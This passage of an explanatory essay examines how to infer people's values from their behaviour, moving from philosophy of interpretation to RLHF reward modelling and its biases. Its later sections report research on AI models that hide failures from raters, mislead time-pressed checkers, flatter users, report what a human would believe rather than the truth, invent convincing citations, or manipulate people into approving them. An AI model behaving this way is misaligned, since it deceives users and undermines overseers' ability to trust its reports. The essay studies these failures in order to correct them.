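Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any values fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Armstrong argues that a similar ambiguity arises even when the observer can see inside the mind. In a simple diagram of the rater's mind, information goes to two boxes, which both send signals to a third that chooses an action. Suppose we label the first two boxes "beliefs" and "preferences" and the third "action selector". The diagram would look the same if we swapped the first two labels.

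The boundaries of the boxes aren't fixed either. Someone could shrink the first two until they only pass information along, and put the rest of the rater's mind in the action selector. This again describes the rater who values nothing, and the description is still simpler than the sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where beliefs end and preferences begin.

One objection is that dividing a system into the right parts usually makes it easier to describe. For example, when hockey teams switch ends after the first period, an observer who knows that each team wants to score in the other's goal can explain the change in a sentence. An observer who doesn't know what the teams want would have to describe every player's movements again. Armstrong replies that the division that gives the shortest description of a mind may not separate preferences from everything else. Which view is right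 about people is partly an empirical question that nobody has yet settled.

The observer can narrow the options by setting stricter conditions for what counts as a preference. Armstrong suggests, for example, that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives. That would often tell the boxes apart, but it could mislabel them if the rater has believed for thirty years that long answers are more accurate and tires of a chatty style in an afternoon. Further assumptions would help, such as that shouting and a red face indicate anger. All of these assumptions come from people's existing understanding of one another, and the observer has to supply them because it can't get them from examining brain cells.

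The rater's brain may also have no separate part that stores her preference, as Dennett's comparison of beliefs with horsepower suggests. The preference could be something an observer calculates from many features of her brain, using a formula that is not itself in the brain. For example, an observer can calculate that Erin treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, even though no cell in her brain has to contain the number four. White-box access would then supply all the inputs to the formula, but the observer would still have to choose the formula.

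### Whether all the physical facts are enough

Lewis had posed this problem in its most general form nine years before he wrote about the calculator. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the position and charge of every particle in him, his entire physical history and what he would have done if things had been different. This person knows nothing yet about what Karl believes, wants or means by his words. Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how anyone could find them out in practice.

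His answer is that they do so through principles that are already part of our ordinary idea of a person. He proposed six:

- *Charity*: Karl should mostly believe and want what we would in his place, given his evidence and upbringing.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he and the people he talks to should generally try to say what is true, and expect this of one another.
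- *Generativity*: the meanings of his sentences should follow from a limited and fairly simple set of rules.
- *Manifestation*: unless he has a reason to deceive, what he is disposed to say should show what he believes.
- *The triangle principle*: his beliefs and desires should stay the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to start with the first two, using all of Karl's behaviour and the evidence Karl has encountered, and then work out what his words mean.

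An observer can use charity and rationalization to learn a lot about the raters' reasons. Erin, Farah and Grace made the same choices because their different beliefs about danger offset their different views of how bad a miss would be. Lewis's investigator knows everything each of them has read and heard. If Erin's evidence would lead a sensible person to put the danger at 20%, charity favours attributing that belief to her. Rationalization then requires a cost ratio of 4 to make sense of her choice. Rationalization also rules out the perverse rater who values short answers and always picks whatever she values least.

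Armstrong and Mindermann would call these principles normative assumptions, and they treat the perverse account as a hypothesis that observation can't exclude. Lewis thought the principles were built into the concepts of belief and desire, so that anything which badly violated them would not count as a person's beliefs and desires. On his view, the perverse account misuses the word "values". In practice, an AI would need the principles either way, because a list of particles doesn't include them.

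The principles are less helpful with ordinary mistakes, such as the rater's leaning towards the second answer. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) argues that critics have often overstated how demanding Lewis's theory is. Lewis expected people to have only "a modicum of rationality", so the theory allows for bad habits. But it doesn't specify how much irrationality it allows, or give a way to tell whether a particular habit is a mistake or an unusual taste.

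Elliott also explains why Lewis would not have worried about failing to find a separate box for each preference. We use numbers to keep track of temperatures because hotter and colder things stand in relations that numbers can mirror, not because a warm room has the number 20 inside it. On Lewis's view, we describe a person's mental states as "believing this" and "wanting that" in much the same way, to keep track of what those states tend to cause. The description can be correct even if the brain has no separate sentence or component for each belief.

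### The sceptical answer

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that the physical facts determine what people mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example. A translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and translates it as "rabbit". But whenever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached part of a rabbit, so "gavagai" could mean that instead. The translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. The answer wouldn't settle the question, because the words translated as "the same as" might mean "part of the same rabbit as".

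The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the usual situation in science, where several theories can fit the evidence. Quine replied that translation has a further problem. He thought that even if we accept a theory of physics and take the physical facts as settled, several translations would still be equally good. He concluded that there is no further fact for a translation to get right. Critics find this hard to accept because it seems to imply that there is no fact about whether even I mean rabbits when I say "rabbit".

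Davidson accepted some of this indeterminacy but thought it was harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a speaker calls emeralds "blue", to use one of his examples, we can say that she believes they are green and uses "blue" to mean green, or that she means blue and is mistaken about emeralds. We could face a similar choice if the rater calls the longer answer "safer" even when it contains a dangerous error. She may falsely believe that it is less likely to hurt anyone, or she may use "safer" loosely to mean "more thorough". If nothing she would ever say or do favoured either account, Davidson would treat them as two ways of describing the same pattern.

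If the two accounts agreed about everything she would do, they would also agree about how she would react when someone pointed out the error, even though they seem to call for different responses from an AI, such as correcting her belief or learning her vocabulary. If she said "then it isn't safer after all", that would be some evidence that she had meant what most people mean by the word. Questioning of this kind probably resolves many apparent cases of indeterminacy.

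Lewis conceded that some indeterminacy would remain, because sometimes no interpretation satisfies all six principles perfectly and several compromises do about equally well. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two very different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. This is more a statement of faith than an argument, since it treats any counterexample as a sign that something is missing. The faith is reasonable in the case of the perverse rater, since nobody takes that interpretation seriously.

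The thief is a more worrying case for anyone who wants to know the rater's reasons. The rater's liking for long answers may be partly a taste, partly a belief about accuracy and partly a habit that she would disown on some days and defend on others. Several interpretations might fit her equally well. In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis said that where the best interpretations conflict, a person's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. A more detailed brain scan would not help with that part of the question, because there would be no answer to find.

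The table shows what an observer with unlimited computing power could settle at each level of access.

| Access to the rater | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A record of past behaviour | How she will probably respond in similar situations | Rare situations, and causes that have always occurred together |
| Full black-box access | Every response she would give | Which of several equivalent procedures she uses, and any desire that is always blocked |
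| White-box access | The procedure she uses, including activity that never affects behaviour | Which parts or patterns count as beliefs, values or mistakes |
| Labelled access | Her beliefs, values and mistakes, as far as there are facts about them | Which of her desires an AI should act on when they conflict or she disowns them |

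## What this means for learning values from human feedback

A company that trains an AI on the rater's clicks has only a thin record of her behaviour and no access to her brain. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the company uses that record to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. It then trains its language model to write answers that score well.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. Engineers start from a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. If two answers get scores r₁ and r₂, the *Bradley–Terry model* converts the scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

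P = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Scores of 3 and 1 give an 88% probability that the rater chooses the higher-scored answer. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose. With scores of 3 and 1, this penalty is 0.13 if she chose the higher-scored answer and 2.13 if she chose the other. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together.

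The formula is a version of noisy rationality and doesn't include her reasons. The reward model receives the question, the two answers and her choice. These don't show whether she wanted a warning, doubted the shorter answer or tends to click on the second option. At best, as Lambert puts it, the reward model compresses many considerations into one number.

### A thousand comparisons

Suppose the rater compares 1,000 pairs of medical answers, and in every pair the longer answer is also the more accurate one. She picks that answer about 90% of the time. This could be because she values accuracy or because she values length, so a reward model that scores answers by accuracy fits her choices as well as one that scores them by length.

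Now suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 pairs, the shorter answer is the more accurate one, and she picks it 45 times. If she values accuracy and follows her preference 90% of the time, the probability of those 50 choices is 0.9^45 × 0.1^5. If she values length and is just as consistent, it is 0.1^45 × 0.9^5. The ratio is 9^45 ÷ 9^5 = 9^40, or about 10^38 to 1 in favour of accuracy. The other 950 pairs do not affect this ratio. Even an observer that initially thought length a million times more likely would favour accuracy once she had picked the more accurate answer seven more times than the longer one.

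So choosing between two reasons is easy once somebody has thought of both and found cases where they conflict. The danger lies in reasons nobody listed and cases nobody sampled. If the accurate answer in every pair also sounded more confident, "she values confidence" would explain her choices as well as "she values accuracy". If none of the questions involved an overdose, the data might not show what she thinks of a very short answer telling someone to call an ambulance.

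Researchers can create some of the missing cases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this for language models acting as raters, by padding some answers and cutting others short. A judge that favours length and a judge that favours quality should both prefer a complete answer to a truncated one, but only the judge that favours length should prefer the padded version to the original. Three of the five judges tended to prefer padded answers but also chose the complete answer over the truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, so they probably responded to both length and quality. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded answers and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

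### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Irving described an early case of this problem on Clearer Thinking. When he and his colleagues at OpenAI first trained language models on human feedback, they limited how many words or pieces of words an answer could contain. Raters thought long answers and long words sounded clever. The model therefore used the full limit every time and chose longer words, which fit more letters into the limit. When the researchers corrected for this, much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared.

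Training can greatly magnify a preference that is barely visible in the data. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number β (different from the β in noisy rationality) sets its strength. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of training. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

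Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between their scores is ln(55/45), or 0.2. If the original model wrote each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the trained model will write the flattering one 88% of the time. If β is 0.02, the value in one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, it will write almost nothing else. Real training stops short of this theoretical result, but the example shows why a 55–45 split among raters does not guarantee the same split in the model's behaviour.

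Training on human ratings might make a model more flattering even if raters don't like flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis in which whether a model becomes more or less agreeable depends on whether the more agreeable answers the original model would write tend to score higher or lower. If its agreeable answers also happen to be its clearest, rewarding clarity could make it more agreeable.

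### Length and flattery in current models

Raters' preference for longer answers doesn't affect all reward models in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on choosing between correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is short | Accuracy when the correct solution is long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
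| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa favoured long solutions, while the other four did better when the correct solution was short. Another reward model, in *PIKA* (2025), picked the longest of five answers for 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Length therefore either had a small effect on its choices or was correlated with something that affected them.

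Penalising length can create a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with such a penalty, and its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and, on open-ended factual questions, less accurate. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty. The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*, and they prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish it from a real fix, because the trained model will write answers unlike those in the set. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with the evidence needed to make the distinction. They recommend checking the trained model's own answers for several features at once, such as length, confidence and flattery. This is good advice, but it only covers features that someone has thought to check.

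In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). A common explanation for flattery is that raters reward models for agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using three datasets of human preferences between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

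The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. This weakens the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter people. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether people reward flattery therefore depends on which people a company asks and how it asks them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that if a dataset is full of correct users, raters might reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded.

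Some flattery appears before models are trained on people's ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user only objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave way more often, including those trained on example answers but not yet on raters' comparisons between answers, so those comparisons can't be the whole cause.

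### Raters who see only part of what happened

The rater can judge only what she sees. Suppose the company's AI now makes a hundred updates to a pharmacy's records, ten of them fail, and she reads only its final report. If one version of the AI lists the failures and another hides the error messages, she prefers the one that hides them because all its updates seem to have succeeded.

Lang, Foote and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation* in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They also describe *overjustification*, in which an AI gives up some performance to make a better impression, perhaps by spending time on a detailed log of work that had gone well anyway. Both can happen when the training method assumes that the rater saw everything.

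An observer that knew what she had seen, and what she believed about the rest, could correct for some of this. But Lang and colleagues show that her feedback may still be ambiguous. Suppose she thinks that nine in ten clean reports are true, and her choices imply that a clean report is worth 9 to her. She might value success at 10 and a hidden failure at 0, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Or she might value both at 9 and not mind hidden failures. The observer can't tell which from her choices between reports, unless some reports distinguish the two outcomes.

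Having too little time can have a similar effect to having too little information. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to check a model's work. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

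### Raters with different aims

Companies usually pool the votes of many raters, who may want different things without saying so. Suppose 55 pharmacists and 45 patients compare four answers:

| Rank | Pharmacists (55) | Patients (45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical | Plain |
| 2 | Plain | Brief |
| 3 | Brief | Rambling |
| 4 | Rambling | Technical |

The technical answer beats each of the others by 55 votes to 45. The plain answer loses to the technical one by that margin but wins every vote against the brief and rambling ones, so it wins about 82% of its votes overall. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on every pairing equally often will give the plain answer the highest score, even though a majority of raters prefer the technical one.

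In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell show that ordinary preference learning combines hidden differences by this method, which voting theorists call a *Borda count*. The plain answer may well be the best compromise. But nobody at the company chose this voting rule, and without the brief and rambling answers in the pool, the technical answer would have won.

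Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range is a sign that the votes depend on something missing from the data. The range doesn't show what is missing, so the company would still have to find out that some of its raters were patients.

### Predicting her answer instead of the truth

Suppose the company wants an AI that answers questions truthfully, and trains it on questions that people have already answered. Christiano points out that the AI could learn either to translate what it knows into terms people understand or to predict what a person would say after seeing the same evidence.

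If a camera shows a cat that is really in the room, both rules give the answer "yes". If somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat that isn't there, a truthful AI would say "no", while an AI that predicts people's answers would say "yes" even if it knew about the hacking. Christiano worries that training may favour the predictor because it is simpler. The predictor needs a model of how people reason from what they see, but it doesn't need a translation between the AI's way of describing the world and ours. He admits that this argument is shaky, since such a translation might be simple too.

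Collecting more human judgements can make the problem worse. The 50 conflicting pairs showed that the rater valued accuracy, but they could show this only because she could tell which answers were accurate. Suppose that 50 other pairs each contain an answer that cites an invented study, and that she believes the citation and picks that answer 45 times. The data now favour "she picks what looks accurate to her" over "she picks what is accurate" by the same 10^38 to 1. That conclusion about her behaviour is correct, but an AI that learned to produce what looks accurate to her would have a reason to invent convincing studies.

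### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a broader mistake behind many of these failures, predicting behaviour while hoping to learn a mental state. Its example is a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and had limited the habit by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders bigger ones. Although it predicts the owner's eating very accurately, the owner would gladly get rid of it.

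Behaviour, like the echoes a submarine receives, can only be interpreted with a model of what produced it. To calculate distance from the time an echo takes, someone must know how fast sound travels through the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salt. Similarly, an observer needs a model of a person's errors to infer what they want from their clicks, even though clicks seem to need no such interpretation.

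The same difficulty affects systems that learn from experts. Engineers often train X-ray software to predict what a radiologist will say, when they want the radiologist's considered judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. As far as they know, developers of such software don't usually record how long the radiologist had been working. Averaging removes random slips, as it did for Goldberg's clinicians, but not a mistake that most tired radiologists make.

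Recording the time of day would help a great deal with tiredness, because nearly everyone agrees that radiologists judge better when fresh. The pantry case is harder because it requires a normative assumption, that the owner's more deliberate choices should count over her choice to eat the Doritos. She would probably accept that assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues take a person's preferences to be what she would choose if she deliberated more, and concede that nobody can hope to measure her "true" preferences.

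### Finding reasons in the votes

One way to catch unlisted reasons is to have a program propose them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a language model each pair of answers with the person's choice and ask it for principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program merges near-duplicates, tests how well each principle reproduces the choices, and keeps the best ones. The method is called inverse because it derives the list of principles from the data, whereas *constitutional AI* starts with a written list and uses it to guide a model's training.

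In a demanding test of the method, the researchers reversed the votes in a set of human comparisons, so the data favoured the answers people had rejected. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed votes. With principles drawn from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed votes on 65 other pairs. The method had therefore captured something about preferences that GPT-4o doesn't share.

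But Findeis and colleagues say that their lists are incomplete summaries and that a different list might summarise the same votes. Like the formulas that fitted Ann and Beth, a principle can reproduce someone's choices without having caused them.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by first finding how the paired answers differ and then testing which differences predict the votes. This separates the preferences a dataset could reveal from those the raters actually had. Across seven datasets, a small number of understandable features accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict. For example, Reddit users liked jokes while the raters in HH-RLHF disliked them, and Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals even when the alternative was toxic. A company can use a list of such features to decide which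 preferences it wants its model to learn. But the list can't show whether an Arena user voted against a refusal because it was unhelpful or because it was preachy, unless the data contain refusals of both kinds.

### Asking for reasons along with votes

Companies could also ask raters to explain their votes. A rater's explanation is weak evidence when she cites a respectable reason, such as a warning in the answer, but it can suggest experiments. If she says the warning decided her vote, the company can delete it and ask her to vote again. If she says one answer "sounds like a leaflet", the company learns of a reason its engineers might never have considered.

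Scores on separate criteria are easier to use than free explanations. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* scored both answers as well as voting for one, and their votes rarely contradicted their scores outright. They rated their chosen answer as less safe than the other in 4.0% of cases and as less accurate in 2.1%. But in 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer scored no better than the other on any safety-related criterion.

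When a clinician's vote contradicted her scores for accuracy or harmlessness, Elhassan and colleagues reversed the vote and ranked the models again. Several of the more cautious models moved up. This is a sensible policy for choosing a medical chatbot, but it assumes that clinicians' scores reflect their values better than their votes do. A clinician might have voted for an answer with a small error because the accurate one was impossible to follow.

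### Training people to fit the formula

A company could change how people choose instead of improving the theory of how they choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a driving game in which each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. People compared short clips of play.

Suppose the goal is five moves away. In one clip, the car makes three moves towards it. In another, the car makes three moves away from it and picks up a coin.

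| Clip | Points so far | Best possible total from here |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | 45 |
| Away, with a coin | −2 | 40 |

A rater who counts the points so far prefers the clip with the coin, while one who judges the quality of the driving prefers the other. Most RLHF methods assume that raters count points. If the rater is judging the driving, such a method will misinterpret her choice and may infer that she cares a lot about coins.

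The researchers tried showing people the relevant totals, training them to use one of the standards, and rewording the question. The totals and the training both brought people's choices close to the chosen standard. Rewording had significant effects only in some settings. In a new game, training in one of the standards had no effect, possibly because the task had become too tiring.

These results are encouraging for tasks with an agreed goal. The researchers set the points themselves, so they could check that they had changed how people expressed a preference and not the preference itself. The company couldn't check this for the rater's values. If it trained her to score answers for accuracy, it would get cleaner data about accuracy, but the data might no longer show her objection to an accurate but heartless answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes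 override their own judgement when they know they are teaching a machine, because they want it to learn better norms than theirs, so some of the rater's clicks may already reflect the norms she wants it to learn rather than her own.

### Debate and help with reflection

Other proposals try to improve the judgement before anyone records it. Irving's best-known idea is *debate*, in which one AI gives an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides which is right. On Clearer Thinking, he gave the example of asking for the best paper on a topic in psychology. A person checking the answer without help would have to read every other paper. It is much easier to have a rival AI look for a better one, and if it can't find one, that is some evidence that the answer is right. In a long argument, the rival can point to the shakiest step, and the person can spend nearly all her time on that.

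A critic could tell the rater that the longer ibuprofen answer cites a study that doesn't exist. She could then vote on accuracy, and an AI would have less to gain from looking accurate. This directly addresses the failures caused by her limited time and knowledge, if the critic knows the study is fake and has an incentive to say so.

Greenberg, the podcast's host, worried that debaters would learn to win by manipulation, perhaps by making the judge feel like a bad person for disagreeing. Irving replied that a single AI seeking good ratings can already manipulate people, and that he expected adding a critic of equal ability to help. This seems right when the manipulation is easy to expose, but less convincing when it still works after someone has pointed it out, as a sad story can.

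### Rules that come with reasons

Written principles can supply some of the reasons that votes leave out. Irving thinks of them mainly as instructions for raters. His example is a chatbot that must not pretend to be a doctor but may answer questions about biology. Doctors, ethicists and biologists could spend a long time working out the vague boundary between the two, and raters could then use the result to make many quick judgements, even though they could never have devised it themselves.

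OpenAI went further in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The Model Spec is its public account of how its models should behave, and the new version rests on five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI removed much of the detailed advice on style, reasoning that capable models need judgement for situations the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models the reasons for its principles.

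Learning reasons can help a model handle cases that nobody sampled. A model that has learned only that raters like warnings may add one to everything, while a model that has learned that a warning is there to prevent harm has some basis for leaving it out when a frightened person needs one clear instruction. But these reasons come from the document and may not be the ones any particular rater acted on. A model could also learn to recite them while its behaviour depended on something else. To check for this, the company would again need cases where the stated reason and the likely alternatives lead to different answers.

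### A good process instead of a list of values

Perhaps an AI doesn't need to recover people's values in full. Irving said that we should try to avoid having to know what human values are, at least in much detail. An assistant that gives people accurate information and helps them think leaves most choices to them. It still needs some idea of what other people would object to, or it would help someone build a bomb as readily as it would help a pharmacist, but that takes much less knowledge than a complete theory of what everyone wants.

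Christiano has similarly argued that if people can stay safe, keep their options open and deliberate well, they can leave many hard questions to their better-informed future selves. An AI that protected those conditions would not have to know in advance what people would conclude. The rater wouldn't have to decide today whether her liking for long answers is a taste or a mistake. She could see the evidence, argue about it and change her mind.

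The main objection is that defining "deliberate well" raises many of the same difficulties. Somebody has to decide how long she should think, whose arguments she should hear and which influences count as help. In the Allais paradox study, some people changed their minds after hearing one side argued. They may have learned something, or they may have given in to a confident expert, and the change of mind looks the same either way.

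It may be easier to agree on a process than on a full set of values. People who disagree about nearly everything can agree that nobody should invent evidence or hide the other side's best argument. Irving would also limit the risk by having people reflect only a little further than they normally do, because long chains of reasoning are hard to check and can reach strange conclusions. But the problem with Christiano's hacked camera also applies here. If an AI controls what people see, they may believe their deliberation is going well when it has gone badly wrong. The rater's approval can't be the only test of whether an AI has helped her think, because an AI that had successfully manipulated her would also have her approval.
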